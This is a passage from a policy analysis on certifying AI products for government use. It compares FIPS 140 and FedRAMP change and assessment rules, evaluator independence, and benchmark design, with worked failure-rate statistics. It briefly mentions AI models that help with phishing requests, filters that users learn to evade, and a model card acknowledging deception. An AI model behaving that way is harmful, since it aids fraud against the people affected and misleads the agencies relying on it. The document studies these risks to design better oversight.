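The laboratory applies the 30 percent limit separately to several categories, including algorithms, security services and self-tests. A vendor that changes two of ten approved services has changed 20 percent of them and can use the lighter procedure if no other category exceeds the limit. The percentage is easy to check but is a crude measure of risk, because one of those two services might generate every key.

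Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes the working group of vendors, testing laboratories and NIST staff that developed the procedure for vulnerabilities. The group wanted a quick way to update a certificate after a vendor fixed a published flaw. Once the certificate is updated, the old version loses its certified status unless the vendor shows that customers can avoid the problem by following the module's published security policy. Under NIST's rules, vendors must also deal with such flaws for as long as the certificate lasts, or risk losing it.

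Even the quick procedure takes time, and the patched module has no certificate until it is finished. An agency can install the patch, in which case NIST regards its data as unprotected, or it can keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers may already know about. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, as an example of why cloud providers may need to patch faster than anyone can retest.

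Vendors must also decide whether to fix bugs at all. Peter Hesse, replying to Hurst on Unmitigated Risk, argued that the rules discourage repairs because any change to the code means an expensive new validation and a wait of a year or more. That overstates the problem for published vulnerabilities and for changes that do not affect security requirements. It is more accurate for a vendor that wants to repair a published flaw and make other security improvements in the same release, since the quick procedure does not allow both together.

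### Patched or certified

Some vendors let customers choose between validated and patched software. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offers both the exact packages that NIST validated and the same packages with security fixes, as its *fips updates* explains. It periodically submits both for revalidation. Canonical's *Overview of FIPS-certified modules* strongly recommends the patched packages. Elsewhere, Canonical concedes that a federal department handling sensitive information will probably have to use the unmodified certified ones.

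In January 2025, FedRAMP issued a policy for cloud services that generally favors software with the latest patches, validated or not, over the certified version (FedRAMP, 2025). It calls such software an "update stream." FedRAMP reasoned that the risk from a known vulnerability can outweigh the value of the certificate, particularly when the patched module descends from a certified one. Many patches don't change the tested cryptographic functions, and a provider can automate the algorithm tests and repeat them with each release. A provider may keep the certified version if, for instance, it has already blocked the vulnerability another way.

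Under the policy's conditions, a provider must state in its security plan whether it normally runs patched or certified modules, and it must tell agencies exactly which versions are in use. It must also keep evidence that each major new version of an update stream goes to the CMVP within six months of release. A provider that uses a module with no certified ancestor must file a plan for replacing it. In practice, certification follows deployment, with a deadline, whereas FIPS 140 alone would require certification first.

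FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach but varies the requirement with the sensitivity of the service. Providers in Class D, the highest, must use certified modules or their update streams, while FedRAMP only recommends or permits them in lower classes. Under a note from October 2026, the exception does not cover a new algorithm that a vendor adds to an update stream, because nobody has validated that algorithm in the module.

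### FedRAMP's move from permission to notice

FedRAMP had a similar problem with changes to whole cloud services. The old procedure covered significant changes, which a 2025 FedRAMP draft defined as those likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the provider analyzed the likely effects and met the agency's authorizing official to discuss them. If both agreed that the change was routine, the provider went ahead and continued its monthly reports. Otherwise, it had to write a formal request and begin engaging an assessor. FedRAMP's *CSP Significant Change Policies and Procedures* has a section on new code releases, which some cloud companies make every day.

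FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) acknowledges that having to ask permission for changes was one of the largest incentives for vendors to build separate government versions of their services. With a separate version, a vendor could improve the commercial product while the government's copy waited for approval. Since February 2026, providers on the traditional path have been able to notify their agency customers instead of asking permission. The new process becomes mandatory for existing providers on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June for those on the traditional path.

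FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by type:

- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches and firewall updates, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, which cover most other improvements to a service, require notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them.
- Transformative changes, such as replacing a critical supplier, require notice 30 business days before the provider starts and again 10 business days before, with further reports afterward.

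A move to a different certification class still requires a new assessment. In an emergency, the provider may make any change at once and supply the paperwork later. Providers classify their own changes but must keep records of how they classified them. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to ask for approval again. FedRAMP hoped that most providers on the traditional path would adopt the process by the end of 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how honestly or accurately providers classify their changes.

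FedRAMP's rules already classify some AI changes. Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change, provided that it does not expose federal data to a new service. A new AI feature that uses federal data differently, for example by training on it, is transformative. Sorting changes by how they affect federal data makes sense for a security program. But a provider could add a model that helps with every phishing request and tell agencies two weeks later, so a rule about model behavior would need different categories.

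### What can change while the name stays the same

An AI product has several parts that affect its behavior, and a vendor can usually change any of them without renaming the model.

| Part | What it is | A change that could affect the phishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | The developer trains the model further to make it more helpful |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go with every request | A new line tells the model to stop lecturing users, and it refuses less often |
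| Tools | Other software the model can operate | The model gains access to email and can send what it writes |
| Filters | Separate checks that block some requests or replies | The vendor loosens a filter after complaints about harmless requests |
| Retrieval data | Documents the product searches for answers | Someone adds a security course with sample phishing emails |
| Sampling settings | Controls on how much chance affects the choice of words | A higher setting makes unusual replies more common |

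An evaluator could put only the weights inside the boundary and test the model without a system prompt, filters or tools. One evaluation would then cover every product built on that model, and the certificate would stay valid through any change except new training. But an agency that connected the model to its email system would be using it in a setup that the evaluation hadn't covered, much as the defense agency did when it put NT on a network. The evaluation could also overstate a product's risk, because a filter might block most of the harmful replies that the bare model gives.

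If the evaluation boundary includes the whole product, the result is more useful to the agency but applies to only one configuration. The evaluator has to record an identifier for the exact weights, the text of the system prompt, the versions of the filters, the tools, the document collections and the sampling settings. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can compare its weights file with the evaluated one. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the agency has to trust the vendor's account of what is running, and a dishonest vendor could substitute a different model.

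FIPS 140's treatment of operating environments suggests a compromise. The evaluator could test a model in a few common configurations, for example with and without access to email, and list them on the certificate. Agencies could use other configurations, but the certificate would not cover them, and the agencies would have to run their own tests. This is stricter than FIPS 140, which lets a ported module keep its certified status. That seems right for AI because changing a model's surroundings can change what it does, whereas AES should give the same output on any machine.

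### One product's year under three rules

Suppose a writing assistant gets its certificate on 1 January. It gave usable help with 60 of 1,500 phishing requests, or 4 percent, which is under the 5 percent limit. Over the year, the vendor edits the system prompt to make answers shorter, fixes a filter that users have learned to evade, adds an email tool, replaces the weights and changes the sampling settings. The product also takes in new documents every night.

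If every change requires recertification, the evaluator sends 1,500 requests before each release. Assume that an evaluation takes 60 days, including review. The evaluations must run one after another because each certificate covers a complete configuration and the evaluator cannot test the next configuration until the vendor knows what the previous one will be.

If recertification depends on the type of change, new weights and new tools need the same 60-day evaluation. Changes to the prompt, filters and sampling settings need only a one-week test with 300 requests, and the vendor may release a safety fix immediately and have it tested afterward. New documents from approved collections need no test.

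Under a notify-and-retest rule, the vendor releases every change immediately and reports it. On the last day of each month, the evaluator sends the live product 1,500 requests that the vendor has not seen, and a failure suspends the certificate.

| Change and date ready | Recertify every change | Recertify by type | Notify and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit, 1 February | Live 2 April | Live 8 February | Live at once; tested 28 February |
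| Filter fix, 15 March | Live 1 June | Live at once; tested by 22 March | Live at once; tested 31 March |
| Email tool, 1 July | Live 30 August | Live 30 August | Live at once; tested 31 July |
| New weights, 1 September | Live 31 October | Live 31 October | Live at once; tested 30 September |
| Sampling change, 1 November | Live 31 December | Live 8 November | Live at once; tested 30 November |
| New documents, nightly | Impossible unless the vendor freezes them | Live at once; untested | Live at once; part of each monthly test |
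| Requests sent in the year | 7,500 | 3,900 | 18,000 |

Recertifying every change does the most harm when it delays the filter fix. The evaluator is still busy with the prompt edit when the fix is ready, so users can keep evading the filter for 78 days. The vendor could withdraw the prompt edit and submit the fix first, but the wait would still be 60 days. Even that is optimistic, since the Go module's first review took over eleven months. At that pace, the February prompt edit would go live the following January.

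The documents updated nightly would change 60 times before the evaluator finished testing one set. The vendor would therefore ask to exclude them, and probably the system prompt, from the boundary, so the rule that seems strictest could cover less of the system than more lenient rules would.

Recertifying by type lets fixes reach users immediately and requires the fewest requests. But it depends on the categories being right, and the size of a change to an AI product is a poor guide to its effect. One sentence in a system prompt can alter a model's refusals more than a round of training does. FIPS 140's 30 percent test would help little here, because nobody can measure the share of a model's behavior that a sentence affects.

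The short test reliably catches only large effects. If the prompt edit raised the true failure rate to 9 percent, the product would fail a 300-request test about 99 times in 100. If the edit raised the rate to 6 percent, which is also over the limit, the product would still pass more than a quarter of the time. With 1,500 requests, it would pass about one time in eighteen. Small changes, each too slight for a short test to detect, could also add up, so the rule would need periodic full evaluations even if no single change required one.

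Notifying and retesting catches that kind of drift because the evaluator tests the system currently in use, including its latest documents. It also removes most of the incentive to leave a flaw unfixed. The GSA clause already requires notice within seven days, but the published accounts mention no scheduled retest. Monthly testing is probably more practical for AI than for cryptographic modules, because a computer can send and grade 1,500 requests in hours, while a FIPS 140 laboratory must read source code.

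The drawback is that agency staff use each change before anyone outside the company has tested it. If the September weights doubled the failure rate, the evaluator would not find out for 29 days. That delay may be tolerable for a prompt edit, but it is harder to accept for the email tool, because nobody can recall a fraudulent message once the assistant has sent it.

Combining these approaches would avoid their worst results. The vendor would hold back new weights and tools until the evaluator had tested them, release safety fixes immediately, and accept a monthly test of the live product instead of the short tests. In the example, this would take 14 full tests and 21,000 requests, and the February prompt edit would run untested for 27 days. FedRAMP's cryptography policy similarly lets providers install a patch first and have the new version validated later.

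## Testing the property instead of the paperwork

Retesting a product after every change helps only if the test measures something the buyer cares about. Buyers often want a property that is hard to observe, such as a network's security or a chatbot's truthfulness, so they ask for something related that an official can inspect in an afternoon, such as a written policy or a screenshot of a setting. This can lead to checkbox compliance, in which a vendor meets the written requirement without providing the property the buyer wanted.

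This can happen without bad faith. Suppose an agency wants its cloud provider to notice intruders. That is hard to measure, because a month without an alarm could mean nobody broke in or nobody noticed. The agency instead requires a policy for reviewing system logs. The provider writes a sensible policy, the assessor confirms that it exists and is up to date, and the agency records the requirement as met. All three have done their jobs, but none knows whether the people who read the logs would recognize an attack.

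### A random number generator that never worked

The algorithm tests in FIPS 140, also called known-answer tests, avoid much of this problem because the laboratory runs the code. If a programmer has mistyped a constant in AES or put bytes in the wrong order, the output will almost certainly be wrong, however good the documentation is.

But a known-answer test shows only that the code works under test conditions. OpenSSL, a project that maintains a widely used encryption library, also had a module certified under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. In December 2013 its project manager, Steve Marquess, announced that a bug found by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University made one of the module's random number generators, Dual EC, unusable. By OpenSSL's count, the module and its variants had passed the algorithm tests several hundred times.

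The bug was in a safety check. In normal operation, a generator had to compare each block of output with the previous one and stop if they matched, in case it had got stuck. The first block has no predecessor, so the module had to generate an extra block for comparison and then discard it. When OpenSSL's code discarded that block, it failed to update the generator's internal state. This caused harm only when the calling program supplied additional input, which OpenSSL's own library did automatically. The generator then reported that it was stuck.

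The laboratories could not test the generator in normal operation, because once the module discards its first block, its output no longer lines up with the list of correct answers. OpenSSL therefore used a test mode that skipped the discard. The bug was in that step, so the generator worked in test mode. With Dual EC switched on, one ordinary command in normal operation was enough to reveal the bug.

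An earlier OpenSSL module had a similar fault with worse effects. OpenSSL announced in 2007 that a coding error in the module's self-test had prevented its generator from ever receiving a fresh seed, the unpredictable value it should start from. The generator kept the seed from the self-test and added only the date and time, so its output was far easier to guess. Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, pointed out that programmers have to add code that makes a generator predictable for the tests. The tests then examine only the predictable version.

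The Dual EC bug showed that nobody was using that generator, so it probably did no damage and may even have protected users. *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* (Edge, 2014) explains that anyone who knew certain secret numbers could predict the generator's output after seeing 32 bytes of it, and that many people suspected that the NSA had them. OpenSSL had asked its laboratory whether it could replace the suspect constants with its own, but the laboratory said that certification required them. A working version would therefore have passed every test and might have left its users open to the NSA. A known-answer test takes its answers from the standard, so it cannot detect a fault in the standard.

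Marquess concluded that FIPS 140-2 testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems." That is too harsh on the algorithm tests, because he was considering a bug they missed, not the errors developers fix to pass them. The case is better evidence that a laboratory should also run the product as customers will.

### How FedRAMP 20x replaces the security plan

Traditional FedRAMP depends much more on documents. A system security plan often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025). An independent assessor tests the service, but only at intervals. A March screenshot of a firewall rule does not show that the rule was still there in April, or that it ever blocked anything.

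FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses the example of a firewall to distinguish two kinds of evidence. A provider must show that its firewall rules are in place and that the firewall actually blocks traffic, for example with figures on blocked and permitted connections. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not simply review documents or screenshots.

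Suppose the company that sells case-management software applies under FedRAMP 20x for Class C, the successor to the Moderate baseline. It needs no agency sponsor. It starts with the Key Security Indicators, 46 short statements of what a secure service does. One is that the company automatically tests changes to the service as it deploys them. Another is that it keeps reviewing whether its machines are configured to limit network traffic.

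For each indicator, the company decides what to do and records the decision, with evidence that the approach works. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) describes this record as the replacement for the system security plan. Where possible, the company gathers the evidence automatically. For example, a program might read every server's settings each night, compare them with the intended settings and save the result. In the first pilot, FedRAMP had companies mark each indicator's requirements as true, false or partial and attach supporting evidence.

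The company supplies much of this as structured data files in a format FedRAMP publishes, so that an agency's software can read them. An independent assessor then checks the evidence and the programs that produced it. In the second pilot, assessors reported on each indicator but could not recommend for or against authorization, and FedRAMP made that decision.

FedRAMP (2026) requires an application for Class B, the level below, to show the service's condition at some point in the previous seven days. The independent assessment supporting the application may be up to three months old.

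The checks continue after certification. Under the second pilot's rules, providers had to repeat automated checks at least every three or seven days, and checks on staff procedures every three months. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required them to treat a failed check, or a check that stopped running, as a security vulnerability. Class C providers must now publish a summary of each indicator's measurements over the past 30 days and, where available, the past year. In October 2026, FedRAMP reduced the summary from a requirement to a recommendation for Class B providers.

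### What the pilots found

FedRAMP tested the new process in two pilots before opening it generally.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Security level | Low | Moderate |
| Who could apply | Any provider of cloud-native software | Providers that had passed Phase 1, priority AI services and some compliance tools |
| Submissions | 26 complete packages | 14 qualifying submissions |
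| Results | First authorizations in late July; 13 reviews finished during the phase | First authorizations on 6 March; six more providers by 27 April |

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that the indicators could show a service's security in nearly real time and improve on yearly manual assessments. It also reports that the packages ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing," and that assessors would have to abandon their usual control-by-control audit. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said too many packages "were not good enough" and took a lot of his team's time, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He blamed himself for inviting anyone to submit one.

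FedRAMP limited entry to Phase 2 and required more of providers, who had to cover at least 70 percent of the indicators with automated checks, according to Amazon's cloud division, AWS. FedRAMP (2026) reports that the approach adapted easily to the higher security level and freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance." Reviews went faster when providers stated clearly what would count as a failed check and when the assessor had reviewed the code behind the check. But assessors said they did not know how deeply to test or how much of the service to cover.

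These results show that some companies can produce the new evidence and that FedRAMP can make decisions from it. FedRAMP published no comparison with services on the traditional path, so the results do not establish that the newly certified services are more secure. The participants were also unusually well suited to the task, since makers of compliance software, who could use their own products, submitted more Phase 1 packages than any other category.

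Teuscher led several Phase 1 submissions and gives the most detailed account from a participant. His team needed only one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on earlier audits. He also found that early design decisions saved work later. For example, his team ran a vulnerability scanner without a separately managed operating system, so it did not have to secure and document one.

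He says the new process takes less time and money than the old one, but he gives no figures for either, and he previously worked for a vendor of compliance software. His experience may also be atypical, because he called the reuse of evidence from earlier audits extremely successful, whereas FedRAMP found that no participants wanted to reuse existing assessments. Both accounts could be right if companies reused the underlying evidence but did not submit the old audit reports.

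FedRAMP 20x is past the pilot stage. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first Class C certification under the final rules around the beginning of November 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported seven certifications in the entry-level Class A and nearly 100 products in process. FedRAMP says agencies already widely use services certified in the pilots, but concedes that it lacks the data to show this.

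### Whether automated checks become new checkboxes

An automated check can be as superficial as a document. Suppose a program confirms every hour that a firewall rule exists, and an engineer then opens a second route into the network that bypasses the firewall. The check will still pass every hour. After a month, the provider will have 720 passing results, which look more convincing than one screenshot but are just as misleading. Providers also write their own checks, so they have a reason to write ones they will pass.

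The wording of the indicators adds to this concern. In the first pilot, one requirement was to "have denial of service protection," which guards against attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. The equivalent in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review the effectiveness of its protection. More than half of the 46 indicators now require persistent review of some kind. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) calls this outcome language, but a review is an activity, and a company can hold reviews without becoming more secure. Another indicator requires providers to review and demonstrate executive support for security, which they may well do with a signed letter.

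FedRAMP addresses this problem by having assessors review the automated checks themselves. In the second pilot, they had to examine whether the automated processes were effective and complete and covered every part of the service. An assessor who followed that rule would ask which routes into the network the firewall program examined, and should find the second route. The current rules also require assessors to confirm that each measure has its intended effect, however the indicator is worded.

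This is a good answer if assessors have the time and skill to carry it out. The confusion over depth in the second pilot suggests that many assessors did not yet know what it involved. FedRAMP 20x also has more paperwork than its 46 indicators suggest. FedRAMP cut the list from 60 mainly by moving ten items into its other rules, more than 150 of which apply to providers.

### What an AI requirement proves

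Perplexity's certificate, like any FedRAMP decision, covers only security. An agency that wants to know whether a product's answers are correct could add several kinds of requirements to a contract, but the ones that are easiest to check provide the least evidence of correctness.

| Requirement | What an official can check | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a system card | The document exists | The vendor has described its product | Whether the description is complete or the product is any good |
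| The vendor ran a benchmark | A test report exists | Someone tested some version of the model | Whether it did well, and whether the agency will get that version |
| The model reached a minimum score | The score, by repeating the test | The model can handle the benchmark's questions | Whether those questions resemble the agency's work |
| The product did acceptably on the agency's own task | Graded results on the agency's own cases | The product can handle cases like those in the sample | Rare errors and new kinds of case |

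xAI's model cards show how little the first requirement can secure. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The card it published later acknowledged deception and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias." Any of these documents would count as a model card under M-26-04, which does not set a minimum level of detail.

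A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, gives more information, but it may not measure what the buyer needs. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to summarize medical files, and a vendor reports a score of 90 percent on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. An exam question gives all the relevant facts in a few lines and lists the right answer among the choices. A veteran's file may run to hundreds of pages, some of them contradictory, and the model has to pick out what matters. A model could score well on the exam questions and still leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary.

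An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. The department might test the model on 1,000 files, 50 of which mention a serious drug allergy. If the model omits the allergy from 20 summaries and makes no other mistakes, it scores 98 percent overall but misses 40 percent of the serious allergies.

The department could find out whether the exam benchmark is useful by running several models on both the benchmark and a sample of its own files. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the department can use the benchmark to eliminate weak offers with little effort before testing the rest properly. If not, it should ignore the score when deciding what to buy.

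### Letting vendors evaluate themselves

Hickok mainly criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate their own models. She argues that AI companies often design the benchmarks as well and can tune their models to do well on them. Her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has urged OMB to require independent evaluation. She also interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that AI evaluations should be independent.

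She is right about the memorandum alone, but an agency buying a language model will usually also have to follow M-25-22, which calls for the agency's own tests where practicable. The gap is widest where an agency decides testing is not practicable, and in existing contracts, which agencies are to modify only "to the extent practicable" under M-26-04.

Independent evaluation would make it harder for a vendor to misreport a score or to test a better version than the one it sells, but it would not make an exam benchmark more relevant to medical files. The laboratories that tested OpenSSL's generator were independent and accredited, yet they missed the bug because the test they ran could not detect it. If an agency can afford only one improvement, a test on its own cases, graded by its own staff, is probably more useful than having an outside laboratory rerun a general benchmark.

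### Rewriting a weak clause

M-26-04 requires that language models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis." Neither the vendor nor the agency can tell from this whether a product complies if it gets one answer in 50 wrong.

Suppose an agency is buying a chatbot to answer the public's questions about disability benefits. The agency's published rules can serve as an answer key for the substance of each reply, though not its wording. The agency could therefore replace the general promise with a test:

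> The agency will draw 1,000 questions at random from those the public sent it in the past year, remove personal details and keep the questions secret from the vendor. The product will answer each question once, using the same instructions, documents and filters it will use in service. Two benefits officers will grade each answer without knowing which vendor's product gave it, and a third will settle disagreements. An answer fails if it contradicts the agency's published rules in a way that could make someone lose money or miss a deadline. A refusal to answer also fails if those rules answer the question. The product passes if no more than 38 answers fail.

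The agency wants a failure rate below 5 percent, or fewer than 50 failures in 1,000 answers. It sets the limit at 38 to allow for chance. A product with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would have 38 or fewer failures only about 4 percent of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

The agency could get the same protection with only 100 questions if it allowed at most one failure, but it would then reject many good products.

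| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 100 questions (at most 1 failure) | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions (at most 38 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 40 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 3 percent | 19 percent | 94 percent |
| 4 percent | 9 percent | 41 percent |
| 5 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 6 percent | 2 percent | Under 1 percent |

A vendor whose product fails 3 percent of the time would lose the contract four times in five under the short test, even though the product meets the agency's goal. The longer test is fairer but takes more work. If each officer spends three minutes on an answer, the first round of grading alone takes 100 hours.

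The sentence about declined questions prevents an easy form of checkbox compliance, since a chatbot that refused to answer anything would otherwise make no errors and pass. The requirement to use the product's normal instructions and filters guards against the OpenSSL problem, in which only the tested mode worked.

The overall limit could still hide a dangerous weakness, as it did with the drug allergies. If a wrong appeal deadline would do the most harm, the agency could add 300 questions about deadlines and allow no failures. A product that fails 1 percent of the time on such questions would have about a 5 percent chance of passing, so a product that passed would very probably have a lower failure rate.

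## Choosing, accrediting and paying the evaluators

After an agency has written a good test, it has to decide who will run it. In the disability benefits example, the agency's own officers graded the chatbot, and none of them would lose a client if it failed. A government-wide scheme cannot staff every evaluation with agency officers, so it has to rely on vendors, private laboratories or a central government team. If it uses private laboratories, it must also decide who chooses them and who pays them.

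### Who can hide a failure

Self-attestation is the fastest arrangement, because a vendor can sign a statement on the day it wants to sell. But if the vendor's own testers find that a model helps with 9 percent of phishing requests, the agency will learn this only if the vendor discloses it.

When a vendor hires a private laboratory, the laboratory also knows if the product fails a test, but the authority may not. Under FIPS 140, the vendor can correct faults before the laboratory files its report, which is a good use of testing. But the vendor could also drop a strict laboratory partway through and start again with a more lenient one.

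If the authority assigns the laboratory instead of letting the vendor choose, the laboratory can report a failure without risking its next job. A government team has no client to lose, but officials may still want to keep quiet about a bad result, for example if they have already promised the product to their staff.

| Arrangement | Who can hide a failure | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor self-attestation | The vendor | Nobody before the sale; the agency carries the risk afterward |
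| Private laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays | The vendor and the laboratory, until the laboratory files a report | The vendor, which can look for a faster laboratory, and agencies waiting for the product |
| Private laboratory that the authority assigns or pays | The laboratory, if the vendor bribes it; the authority, if it does not publish results | The vendor, which cannot switch, and agencies waiting for the product |
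| Government team | The government | Vendors and agencies, which all depend on one queue |

Who chooses the laboratory and who pays it are separate decisions. An authority can assign laboratories at random and still require vendors to pay them. Paying laboratories from public funds while letting vendors choose them would achieve much less, because laboratories would still need to please vendors to get work.

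### How a cryptographic laboratory gets accredited

NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits the laboratories that test modules for FIPS 140. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell et al., 2022) describes the process. A laboratory applies for particular test methods and submits the documents that govern its work, such as its procedures for training staff and keeping records. Its staff must then pass an exam on the standards and test methods before NVLAP schedules a first visit.

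Two or more assessors typically spend two to three days at the laboratory. They quiz the staff, watch how the team works together, read test reports and training records, and inspect the equipment and physical security.

For some test methods, NVLAP also gives the laboratory a product built to violate the standard in one or more places. The laboratory has to find and document the faults and identify the requirements that the product fails. Of NVLAP's checks, this is the closest to how the laboratory itself tests a module, and it is much harder to pass with good paperwork alone.

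After accreditation, NVLAP treats the reports a laboratory submits to the CMVP as continuing proficiency tests. It can suspend or revoke the accreditation if those reports are incorrect or deficient, key technical staff leave, the laboratory does not fix problems that assessors found, or it submits too few reports.

The impartiality rules deal mainly with laboratories that test their own work. Staff may not test a module that they designed, coded or wrote original documentation for. They may reorganize the vendor's existing documents, but the laboratory must disclose this when it submits its report. An outside laboratory may have no financial interest in the work other than its fees. The handbook's general rules, which also cover other kinds of security testing, let the company that made the product own the laboratory, as long as the laboratory is organizationally independent. NIST describes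 the laboratories that test cryptographic modules as independent.

### What FedRAMP asks of its assessors

FedRAMP leaves the first stage to a private body, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). FedRAMP tells firms to expect at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity program before they qualify. A2LA checks that the staff are technically competent and that the firm complies with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize the firm.

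To keep that recognition under the rules in force since July 2026, a firm needs a favorable review from A2LA every year and a full reassessment every two years, according to FedRAMP (2026). It has 75 days to correct any problems A2LA finds. If it takes longer, FedRAMP marks it as "in remediation" on the public marketplace and requires a corrective action plan. Work by staff who lack the required qualifications does not count. A firm that loses its recognition twice can never get it back.

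A firm also has to wait two years after advising a provider on a cloud service before it can assess that service. This prevents the firm from grading its own advice, but a provider that dislikes the result can still choose a different assessor the following year.

Both programs require a minimum amount of work. FedRAMP assessors must complete at least two assessments every two years, and NVLAP requires a set number of reports. Regular practice presumably keeps testers competent, but the requirement also makes a laboratory with few clients depend on them for its accreditation as well as its income.

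Accredited firms do not always do good work. At a meeting with assessors, FedRAMP complained that the assessors' reports persistently fell short in documentation and in the accuracy and completeness of testing, which forced providers to resubmit their packages several times. The assessors said the high cost of training junior staff kept their teams from growing. Both sides agreed to revise the training and certification requirements to lower that cost while still ensuring that assessors were competent.

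FedRAMP has since given assessors less influence over the outcome. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the second pilot's ban on recommendations now applies wherever FedRAMP itself makes the decision. Assessors must explain their methods and concerns to FedRAMP. They may offer general advice but may not tell a provider that a particular design will pass. A lenient assessor could still play down a weakness but could no longer recommend approval.

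### Why a competent laboratory might be lenient

Accreditation shows that a laboratory can find faults but doesn't change who hires it. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that vendors under FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories with high standards had complained of losing business.

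The threat of losing accreditation should counter this, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where an authority had revoked a laboratory's license. In an earlier paper, Murdoch, Anderson and Saar Drimer suggest that agencies fear undermining confidence in the scheme or driving evaluation work abroad.

This is fairly weak evidence of how often laboratories are lenient. The complaints came from laboratories that had lost business, and an absence of revocations could also mean the laboratories were good. The CMVP's review also limits how lenient a laboratory can be, although a reviewer may not be able to tell from a report that the tester stopped looking early.

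Murdoch and colleagues contrast these schemes with the Orange Book, under which the NSA evaluated products itself. They acknowledge good economic reasons for moving to private laboratories. Government testing had problems too, as the confusion over Windows NT's rating showed.

### The payment terminals

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two card terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed an evaluation for Visa. A manufacturer could meet Visa's requirements in several ways, including by showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a bug would take more than ten hours.

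The researchers bought terminals online for less than $20 each. Both models protected the bank's encryption keys fairly well, but the customer's card details and PIN traveled unencrypted between the card and the terminal. The researchers reached that connection on the Ingenico by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole in a compartment at the back, and on the Dione by drilling a 0.8-millimeter hole and inserting a needle. A thief could use the intercepted data to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and obtained a BBC journalist's PIN.

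The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. APACS had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report and refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it, so outsiders could not complain to the licensing authority. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria certification, said the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified," so no certification body had overseen the work.

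APACS did not withdraw the terminals, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico model before the paper appeared.

The secrecy made it impossible to find out whether the laboratory had been lenient with a client, careless or simply wrong. Drimer and colleagues suspected that no compact, cheap terminal could have met the requirements, in which case an honest laboratory should have failed every product. A purchasing rule for AI could avoid such secrecy by requiring that every certificate name the evaluator and that at least a summary of each report be published.

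Drimer and colleagues also proposed rewarding outsiders for checking the evaluators, with a mandatory payment for each vulnerability found in an evaluated product. The payment would be $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the depth of the evaluation. The banks chose the approved terminals while customers often paid for fraud, so neither the banks nor the manufacturers had much reason to look for flaws.

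### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment affects an evaluator's findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

The auditors already faced rules much like those for security laboratories. Team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified teams every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify an auditor for false reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about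 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 factories, assigning about half of them at random to a new system in which the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

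Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
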